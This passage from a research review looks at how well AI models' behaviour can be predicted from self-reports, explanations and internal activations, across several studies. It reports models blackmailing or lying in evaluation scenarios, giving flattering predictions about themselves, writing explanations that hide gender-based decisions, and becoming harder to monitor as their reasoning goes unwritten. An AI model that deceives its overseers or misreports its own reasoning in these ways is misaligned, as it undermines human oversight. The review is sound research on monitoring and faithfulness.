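- lying under pressure;
- blackmailing, leaking secrets or letting someone die in scenarios that threaten its goals.

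Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting twelve model configurations. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. For the second item on the list, the conditions were exam subjects, and the behaviour was giving up a correct answer. A method had to predict the rate for every condition, and its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it had to identify the conditions where the behaviour was more common. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, which scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between subjects.

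These are the average correlations for the main methods, on conditions that the researchers had set aside for the final test:

| What the forecast used | Who or what the question was about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
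| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | No question asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the safe conclusion is that taking "you" out of the question did not make the forecasts worse. The models' answers about themselves also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27).

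The rows that use the model's record come closest to testing for privileged access, because both forecasters had the same information. The outsider did better, this time by more than chance would easily explain. This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 is a better forecaster than some of the small models. But the models' forecasts also improved no more when they were given their own record than when they were given another model's, which is hard to explain if they have privileged access to themselves.

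The last row is the cross-model average, which is the average rate among the other models in the same condition. At 0.53, it predicts far better than self-report. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the average requires running the same tests on other models, and anyone who can do that can usually test the model in question too. Blandfort and Pawar use the average mainly to find out how much of each behaviour the models share.

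The most expensive method was to have a language model write similar scenarios and then to observe what the model under test did in them. Its score averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 on the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and deaths. For the other behaviours, a scenario that sounded like the real test was often a poor substitute for it.

### How much was there to know?

Even a perfect forecaster would not have scored 1, because the measured rates are noisy. Suppose a model truly gives in on 30% of law questions. A test of 20 questions could easily show 20% or 40%, so a forecaster who correctly said 30% would look wrong. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect:

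ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same rates. If it is 0.64, a forecast can correlate at most 0.8 with the measured rates, so a forecast that correlates 0.4 reaches half of this ceiling. The researchers left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the rest, self-prediction with the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain the low scores.

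A low score could also mean that a model had nothing special to know about itself. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to one model:

specific share = 1 − (correlation with the cross-model average / ceiling)²

If a model's rates correlate 0.4 with the cross-model average and the ceiling is 0.8, the specific share is 1 − (0.4/0.8)², or 75%. For exam questions the share was only about 4%, because the models did poorly on the same subjects. Even perfect self-prediction could hardly have beaten a good generic forecast there, so a model's failure to beat one is little evidence that it predicts itself poorly. On the airline tasks, where the models behaved very differently, the share reached about 97%.

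Privileged access should therefore show up in the airline tasks, but the results point away from it. When the models saw the opening of each task, their forecasts about themselves correlated 0.11 with how often they broke the rules and 0.22 with how often they handed the customer over. Their forecasts about AI agents in general did worse, at −0.09 and 0.02, but *other* models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. The evidence against self-knowledge is weakest in these tasks, where there was most to know, because each correlation rests on just seven conditions per model and a model that sees only the opening has to guess how a long argument with a customer will develop.

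Self-prediction did add something. After the researchers accounted for the cross-model average, self-prediction with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour, mostly from demographic bias and giving in to users. They point out that a model could achieve this by reading the items carefully, without knowing anything about itself.

### The flattering answer

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. On the six evaluations of behaviour that is harmful when common, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but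 they had predicted beforehand that the models would understate their rates.

A constant bias in the model's answers would not affect the correlations, but a flat denial that it would act does. When the researchers instead asked which of two situations was more likely to lead the model to act, it could answer without giving any particular rate, and the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

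A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence. A developer who can't run the test would do better to ask what capable AI agents in general would do, because the answer is about as accurate and less flattering to the model. More capable models may eventually predict their own behavior better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), which is no clear sign of improvement but doesn't rule out a modest one.

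### Teaching a model about itself

Models predict their own behaviour poorly without training, but training them to do so can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour they were trained on, but they also began to behave differently. Suppose a model gives in to 40% of users and learns to predict that rate. If the same training lowers the rate to 25%, the prediction is out of date, and retraining the model on the new figure may change its behaviour again.

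The improvement was also narrow. Learning to state rates for whole conditions did not help the models predict single items, and learning to predict single prompts did not help them describe their general tendencies.

Three months earlier, Guo, Ruis and colleagues had reported a more hopeful result in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, exam questions that contained a hint, and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They got the correct replies by running the original model with and without the hint. During training, they also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour.

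Its behaviour drifted somewhat anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different replies, the model's reply matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in personal disputes told in the first or third person, and 63% when it was asked whether a user's stated role affected its refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

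Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the replies fitted the old behaviour better than the new. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the training replies at every step so that a chosen share of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. With 70% agreement, the coupling appeared. At 60% or less, the replies stopped being accurate about either version of the model. This agreement can't be the whole explanation, because an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against it. Training on replies that described a Llama model also produced the coupling, even though they agreed with those for Qwen in only 53% of cases, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

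The model's replies about hints also changed along with its behaviour when the researchers added warm, empathetic conversations, of a kind known to increase sycophancy, to its training. This would help developers, since OpenAI's sycophantic update came from training changes whose combined effect nobody had foreseen. But the model could report only on the one kind of influence it had learned to answer questions about, so someone would have had to choose the right question beforehand.

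Copying activations from one prompt to another gives some evidence of how the coupling works. The changes that most affected the model's answer also tended to affect its reply about that answer, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This fits the idea that a model predicts itself by partly running the decision.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar's main figures come from models without training in self-prediction, and such models did badly in Binder's experiments too. Guo's models had that training, and each question concerned one change to one input, with a short answer or a simple choice between refusing and complying. A model can perhaps work that out while it reads the question. It can't do the same for a rate across many long conversations, because no single run of the model contains that rate.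 (This difference is not enough on its own. With the exact items in view, Blandfort and Pawar's models also predicted one item at a time, and still did no better than a generic forecast.)

The penalty on drifting may explain why the self-descriptions of one group's models kept up with changes in their behaviour while those of the other group's models fell behind. The studies also made different comparisons. Guo and colleagues mainly asked whether a model described its present self better than its past self. A model could pass that test and still do no better than an outsider who had watched the same changes. In one experiment, a model that had learned to answer nonsense questions could say how a hint affected its answers, while a comparison model that had never seen the questions could only guess. The comparison model was therefore not an equally informed outsider.

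A stricter test would train a model on several behaviours, with the penalty, and then ask it about one left out of the training. It would compare the model's answers with predictions from a similar model given the same records of the first model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and they leave open whether training on more kinds would carry over to new ones.

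## Testing explanations by whether they improve prediction

A forecaster who can't rely on a model's predictions of its own behavior can still ask it why it made an earlier decision and use the answer to predict what it will do next. Checking that prediction also tests the explanation. The shoppers who said they chose their stockings for quality implied they would choose the same pair wherever it lay on the table, so anyone who believed them would have predicted their choices badly once someone rearranged the display.

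Researchers use this idea to measure simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trace two tests of it to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

- In *forward simulation*, the observer sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

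Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant earns too little. In a counterfactual test, a researcher might raise the applicant's income, or change only the postcode, and ask whether the model would still refuse.

### What the explanation has to add

Observers who read the explanations might correctly predict 80% of the bank's decisions, but observers who saw the same applications and decisions without the explanations might do just as well. The useful measure is therefore the gain in accuracy from adding the explanations.

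An explanation can also improve predictions by revealing the answer. LIME, a popular method, fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around a single input and reports the probability predicted by that sum. In a forward test, a reader who sees "probability of approval: 0.93" can forecast the decision without understanding how the model makes it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. In a counterfactual test, the explanation covers only the original input, so it can't simply contain the answer for the altered one.

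A subtler problem is that observers can predict a competent model by working out the right answer themselves. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an "explanation" that just teaches calculus, which would help people predict any model that is good at calculus but contains no information about the model. *ALMANACS* therefore asks only questions without an objectively correct answer. Hase and Bansal instead chose test items on which the model was wrong half the time.

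### Explanations that people liked and could not use

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods by having 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the review classifications and 71% of the income classifications.

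Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). A "prototype" method, which classifies an input by its resemblance to a stored example and shows people that example, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points (1 to 18). Even these results are shaky, because they come from twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would produce one significant result on average if no method worked.

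In one of the failures, a method called Anchor, which looks for words that nearly guarantee the model's verdict, picked "bittersweet" from a positive review. The altered review had "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and gave the students no basis for predicting the verdict.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a verdict. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether a student would forecast correctly. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings, but on the income data it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

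Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than lists of weights but can mislead just as badly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. This is a sensible account of Morocco, and anyone who read it would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

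Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision. They took related questions to which the explanation implied an answer and counted how often the model gave that answer. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. People's explanations of their own answers had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations on the same questions. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how sound people judged the explanations to be. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

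These precision figures lack a baseline. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's answer about the BLT might have predicted its other answers fairly well, in which case a precision of 80% overstates what the explanations contributed.

### A benchmark on which nothing helped

ALMANACS did have a baseline without explanations. Mills and colleagues built scenarios on twelve safety-related topics, such as sycophancy and power-seeking, with slots for five interchangeable phrases. They recorded how likely two small language models were to answer yes to each version. GPT-4 then predicted those probabilities for new versions, some of which contained phrases that did not appear in the examples. GPT-4 received the ten most similar examples with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations.

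The researchers tried four kinds of explanation: the model's own account of its reasoning, a similar question that it had answered differently, and two ways of listing the words that had mattered most. None of them reliably improved predictions. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, on a scale where zero is perfect. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

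The fault probably lay in the explanations rather than in GPT-4's ability to use them. Mills and colleagues tested this ability by replacing the language model with a simple formula based on a weighted sum, for which they could write true explanations by hand. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the actual weights reduced it to 0.16. However, a weighted sum is much easier to explain than a language model. Ten human predictors, who each worked for 40 hours on a sample of the original questions, also got no clear overall benefit from the four methods.

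### Eighteen models explain themselves

By 2026 the results looked better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for driverless cars.

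A model read one record, such as a patient's details, then gave one of two possible answers and an explanation. The researchers paired the record with a similar one. In every dataset except the moral dilemmas, the second record was also real and differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five predictor models then forecast the first model's answer to the second record, with and without the explanation. The test used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets.

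Raw gains are hard to compare, because a predictor that is already 95% accurate can't gain 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, the normalised gain is 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.30, so the explanations reduced the number of errors by 30%. A rise from 95% to 96.5% would also score 0.30. A negative score means the explanations made the forecasts worse.

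All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
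| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better ones. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference. A model's stated confidence was a better indicator of how useful its explanation would be. Explanations given with high confidence raised prediction accuracy by about 12 points, compared with 4.5 for those given with low confidence, even though the confident answers were no more likely to be correct.

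Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. For Qwen 3 32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have had a normalised gain of only 78%, though that is still well above 36%.

The gain also depended on the predictor. Explanations improved Qwen3-32B's forecasts by 12 points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 5. Without an explanation, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B with one (77%). The comparison is rough because Gemini's figure comes from fewer pairs, but it suggests that a forecaster might gain as much from using a better predictor as from getting an explanation.

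One effect of the explanations was to reduce false predictions of change. When a model gave the same answer to both records, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a different answer 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. A rule that always predicts no change would never make this mistake, though it would miss every real change, so it would be a useful extra baseline.

### Whose explanation is it?

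Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped by swapping each explanation for one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved prediction slightly more in all five families, even when the replacements came from stronger models. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

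The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each outside model had explained its own answer to the question, not the tested model's, and had no information about how the tested model usually decides. An outsider who had read a few hundred of the tested model's decisions might have closed the gap of two to four points.

The success of the borrowed explanations matters more to a forecaster. They produced roughly nine tenths of the gain even though they came from a different model, so most of what helped was probably something the models had in common, such as associations between particular symptoms and heart disease.

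### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened for about 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. The label is a little harsh, since the count includes any pair that all five would have got wrong without the explanation.

It fits one of their examples, though. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Then the researchers swapped the men and the women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the car to drive on again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A reader who assumed that it would spare the women would have predicted both decisions,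 but GPT-5.2 hadn't mentioned gender in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

Most of the misleading explanations do not seem to hide a prejudice. In the income data, the predictors were no more likely to make shared errors when the two records differed in sex, race or age. Differences in education and occupation made such errors more likely. In the breast cancer data, a difference in radiation therapy made a misleading explanation about 1.8 times as likely. The models may simply have had difficulty explaining how they used these facts.

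### How far the choice of questions decides the result

The average normalised gain was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model scored below zero, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored −30%. When Mayne and colleagues tried a test of social stereotypes, the gain was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. In a separate experiment, the gain shrank as the patient record being predicted became less like the one explained.

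The measured gain also depends on what information the predictor starts with. In the main test, this included the model's answer to the first record. With a baseline that lacked this answer, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. That model gave almost the same answer every time, so seeing one answer was very informative, whatever the explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of altering the same questions. One was to add context, so that "Is this animal a good pet?" might become a question about a large wild tiger. A model's answer to that is easy to guess. Without explanations, the stronger of their two AI predictors did better on questions with added context than on any other kind, so explanations had less room to improve its predictions.

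Explanations improved the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points on average, and the stronger one's by 15. These gains are larger than those Mayne and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the predictors could decline to guess. On the questions with added context, the weaker predictor scored only 40.5% without an explanation, below the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation could raise such a score just by getting the predictor to answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by making people predict every item.

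A normalised gain of 30% on medical records is no reason to expect the same gain on other material, where explanations may not help at all. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of model behaviour "in the wild" and found that those given by two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, many of them wrong.

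### Useful but unfaithful, faithful but useless

Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that an explanation of what really drove a decision should help people predict similar ones. But an unfaithful explanation can also improve predictions. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, approves everyone else, and gives low income as the reason for each refusal. If 90% of people in those postcodes have low incomes and 90% of people elsewhere don't, a reader who believes the explanation will predict 90% of the decisions correctly. The same reader will wrongly predict approval for any refused applicant who gets a large pay rise and stays at the same address.

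Whether a test catches this depends on which altered inputs it uses. Mayne and colleagues had good reason to use real records, since invented ones can describe medically impossible patients, but real records preserve most of the correlations that let a false explanation succeed. Swapping the men and the women changed gender and nothing else that mattered, so it exposed GPT-5.2's false explanation.

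A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, but no human can read them. An explanation may also rely on beliefs of the model that the reader doesn't know. If a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights, the explanation may be accurate, but it won't help a reader predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill unless the reader knows the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

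Mills and colleagues argue that any faithful and complete explanation must make a model predictable, but this holds only for a reader who can work out the explanation's consequences. The rules of Langton's ant explain the ant faithfully and completely, yet nobody foresaw from them that it would take a diagonal path.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the Qwen 3 models, this reasoning was less useful for predicting their behaviour than the explanations they wrote for the user. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, which may have made the useful parts of the reasoning harder to find. Chen and colleagues, and later Hong and Roth, also found that reasoning written before the answer was no more useful overall than an explanation written after it.

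The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage six-minute problems at most.

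Mayne and colleagues expected this trend and cite it in their summary of the work as a reason to test explanations by prediction. An explanation can accurately describe how a model decided even if the model didn't need to write it down to decide, so the test still works when the real reasoning is invisible. But the models had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning in these datasets. A model that explains its heart disease diagnoses accurately might still hide its reasons for cheating, and the test would reveal this only if it included pairs of inputs on which the model cheats.

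## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on its explanations. But those activations usually come from familiar inputs, and two networks that give the same answers on familiar inputs may still differ on unfamiliar ones, like the two judges who agree about every first offender. To test whether activations help predict such differences, researchers need many networks that behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 such networks for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

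### Counting brackets or nesting them

Each network read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered "true" or "false". In the training data, every "true" string was properly nested, like `(())`, and every "false" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `()))`. A network could therefore get every answer right by following either of two rules:

- *Counting:* answer "true" if there are as many opening brackets as closing ones.
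- *Nesting:* answer "true" if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The two rules give different answers for the string `())(`. It has two brackets of each type, so the counting rule gives "true". But after three symbols there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the nesting rule gives "false". The training data contained no strings like this.

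Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. They varied the number of layers and attention heads, the penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the order of the data. All of the networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 strings like `())(`, 66 networks output "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 output "false" at least 90% of the time. Many of the rest were in between.

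Eighteen of the one-layer networks instead answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. This rule gets half of the familiar "false" strings wrong, so the networks can't have used it on familiar strings, and no test on those strings would have revealed it. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings like those they trained on.

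### Forecasting the rule from attention

The researchers looked at what each attention head drew on at the end of the string, where the network outputs its answer. They called a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In the familiar string `())(((`, only the third symbol is a violation. A network that counts brackets can reject this string from the totals alone, since it has four opening brackets and two closing ones. If a head treats the third symbol differently from the other five, the network is computing something needed only for the nesting rule.

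Li and colleagues therefore searched for heads whose attention separated violations from other brackets on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They forecast that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer more than half the time. About a third of the networks that did so had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

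Anyone who trains a network also knows its settings, which are an obvious baseline. One-layer networks never learned nesting, for example, while two-layer networks tended towards it. The researchers compared three forecasts by AUC:

| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that separates violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
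| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column shows forecasts for networks whose combination of layer count and weight penalty the forecaster had not seen before. The settings gave the best forecast when the forecaster had seen other networks with the same settings, but were almost useless when it had not. The attention patterns also became less informative, but they still did clearly better than guessing.

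The general statistics, such as how much attention went to the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than the interpretable head, so a forecaster did not need to know what the head was tracking. But knowing this suggests a forecast by itself, whereas the researchers could use the statistics only after fitting them to networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they had already observed.

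### Forming questions in English

The second experiment used 79 networks of about 19 million parameters that turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. These were the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

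Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Its presence predicted, with an AUC of 0.76, which networks would follow the main-clause rule. All 79 networks had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order, so the settings could not have predicted which networks would follow the rule.

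Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule, but the paper's figures imply that about two thirds of all the networks did, so knowing about the head improves the forecast only modestly. It's also unclear why the head should indicate that rule. The main auxiliary is always the first one in the familiar sentences, so a head that helped to move the first auxiliary could show the same pattern. The researchers found the connection by comparing networks, and the pattern alone doesn't imply it.

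### Disabling the heads

The natural explanation for the bracket result is that the predictive heads carry out the nesting rule. The researchers tested this by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention evenly and checking how this affected the answers.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other brackets. Ablation made nesting answers less common in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but more common in networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads indicated that a network followed the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves made it do so less often.

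The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified them on familiar strings, which are all a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to make nesting answers less common. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. So a predictive head can work against the rule it predicts, but many of the heads a forecaster would have used probably supported it.

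In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed the average share of main-clause answers by less than one percentage point.

A head's ablation effect on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The correlation was unlikely to be high because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Still, a researcher who disabled a head and saw no change on familiar strings might badly underestimate its effect on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar strings but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

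### Finding a causal variable by swapping activations

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started instead with the parts of a model that do drive its answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be correct.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price is within a range, such as $5 to $10. Earlier research suggested that language models do this by checking whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" only if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, a value inside the model that affects the answer.

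The researchers could look for the lower-limit check by swapping activations between two runs:

1. Run the model on a $3 item. The lower-limit check is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a $7 item. The lower-limit check is true, and the answer is "yes".
3. Run the $3 prompt again, but replace the activations in one chosen place with those from the $7 run.
4. If that place holds the lower-limit check, the answer should change to "yes", because $3 is already below the upper limit.

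One successful swap doesn't show that the place holds the result of the lower-limit check, because the swap would also succeed if the place held the price itself. Taking the activations from a $12 item instead would distinguish the two possibilities. A price of $12 passes the lower-limit check but exceeds the upper limit, so swapping only the check's result into the $3 run should produce "yes", whereas swapping in the whole price should produce "no".

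Huang and colleagues ran an automated search for the combination of activations that, when swapped, gave results matching the two-check account on the most pairs of prompts. The search found both checks between layers 8 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

### From the variable to a forecast

Their first forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the researchers have studied the model only on prices in dollars, and it now has to say whether a £7 item costs between £5 and £10. They copy the activations for the lower-limit check from the £7 run into many dollar runs that the model answered correctly. In runs where the item was too cheap, the answer should change to "yes". If it changes in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably handled the pounds properly. If the answers don't change as expected, the model's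 answer about the £7 item is more likely to be wrong. The researchers test the upper-limit check in the same way.

The second method, value probing, takes less work. The researchers train a classifier on familiar prompts to tell "true" from "false" using the activations that encode the check. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence as the forecast. If it assigns a 98% probability to "true", they expect a correct answer, but if it assigns only 55%, they expect a mistake. Training the classifier requires no examples of wrong answers, but the method would miss a case where the model clearly computed the wrong value.

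They tested both methods on five tasks, each with two alterations that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how one should solve the task:

- judging whether a price is within a range, with a different currency sign or with typos;
- naming the person whom a sentence mentions only once, with the names of Chinese poets or with a reworded prompt;
- naming a city's country, with a prompt in another language or with unhelpful examples;
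- answering multiple-choice exam questions, with new labels for the options or with a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A";
- obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter, with longer passages from the books or with a reworded question.

One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Another was a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, usually with the activations at the last token of the prompt as input.

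On the altered prompts, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods and did best in eight of the ten tests. These are the results for four of them, using the best version of the confidence measure:

| Alteration | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
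| Names of Chinese poets | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Unhelpful examples of cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

On ordinary dollar prices, the last-token probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. A forecaster who chose between them based on familiar prompts would have picked the probe, which failed when the currency changed.

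The cities task shows a more gradual change. When the examples in the prompt were both Vietnamese cities, the model got 89% of the answers right, and its confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUC of 0.90. When both were cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence to 0.69. The AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.9.

The model's confidence did better than both new methods on the longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.93, and slightly better on ordinary exam questions. For the exam questions, the researchers knew something about how the model picks an option but very little about how it does abstract algebra or international law. Both new methods need at least a partial account of how the model solves the task, and nobody has one for most of what people ask language models to do.

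### Must a predictive feature be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. They tested many places in the model and found that a large number predicted whether the model's answer would be correct on familiar prompts, but very few did on altered ones. Those few were largely the same places that affected the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a reason to distrust ordinary probes. The features that a probe relied on most had little overlap with those that affected the model's output. Disabling features that only the probe used changed the probe's readings but not the model's behaviour. But this doesn't show that forecasts based on such features are bad.

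Li and colleagues argue that a sign can be useful for prediction without being a cause, just as geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without supposing that the hair affects the drug. Their best evidence comes from the sign-matching heads, because disabling the sign had the opposite effect from the one expected if it were a cause. The question-forming heads are weaker evidence, because a backup elsewhere in the network could explain why disabling them changed nothing.

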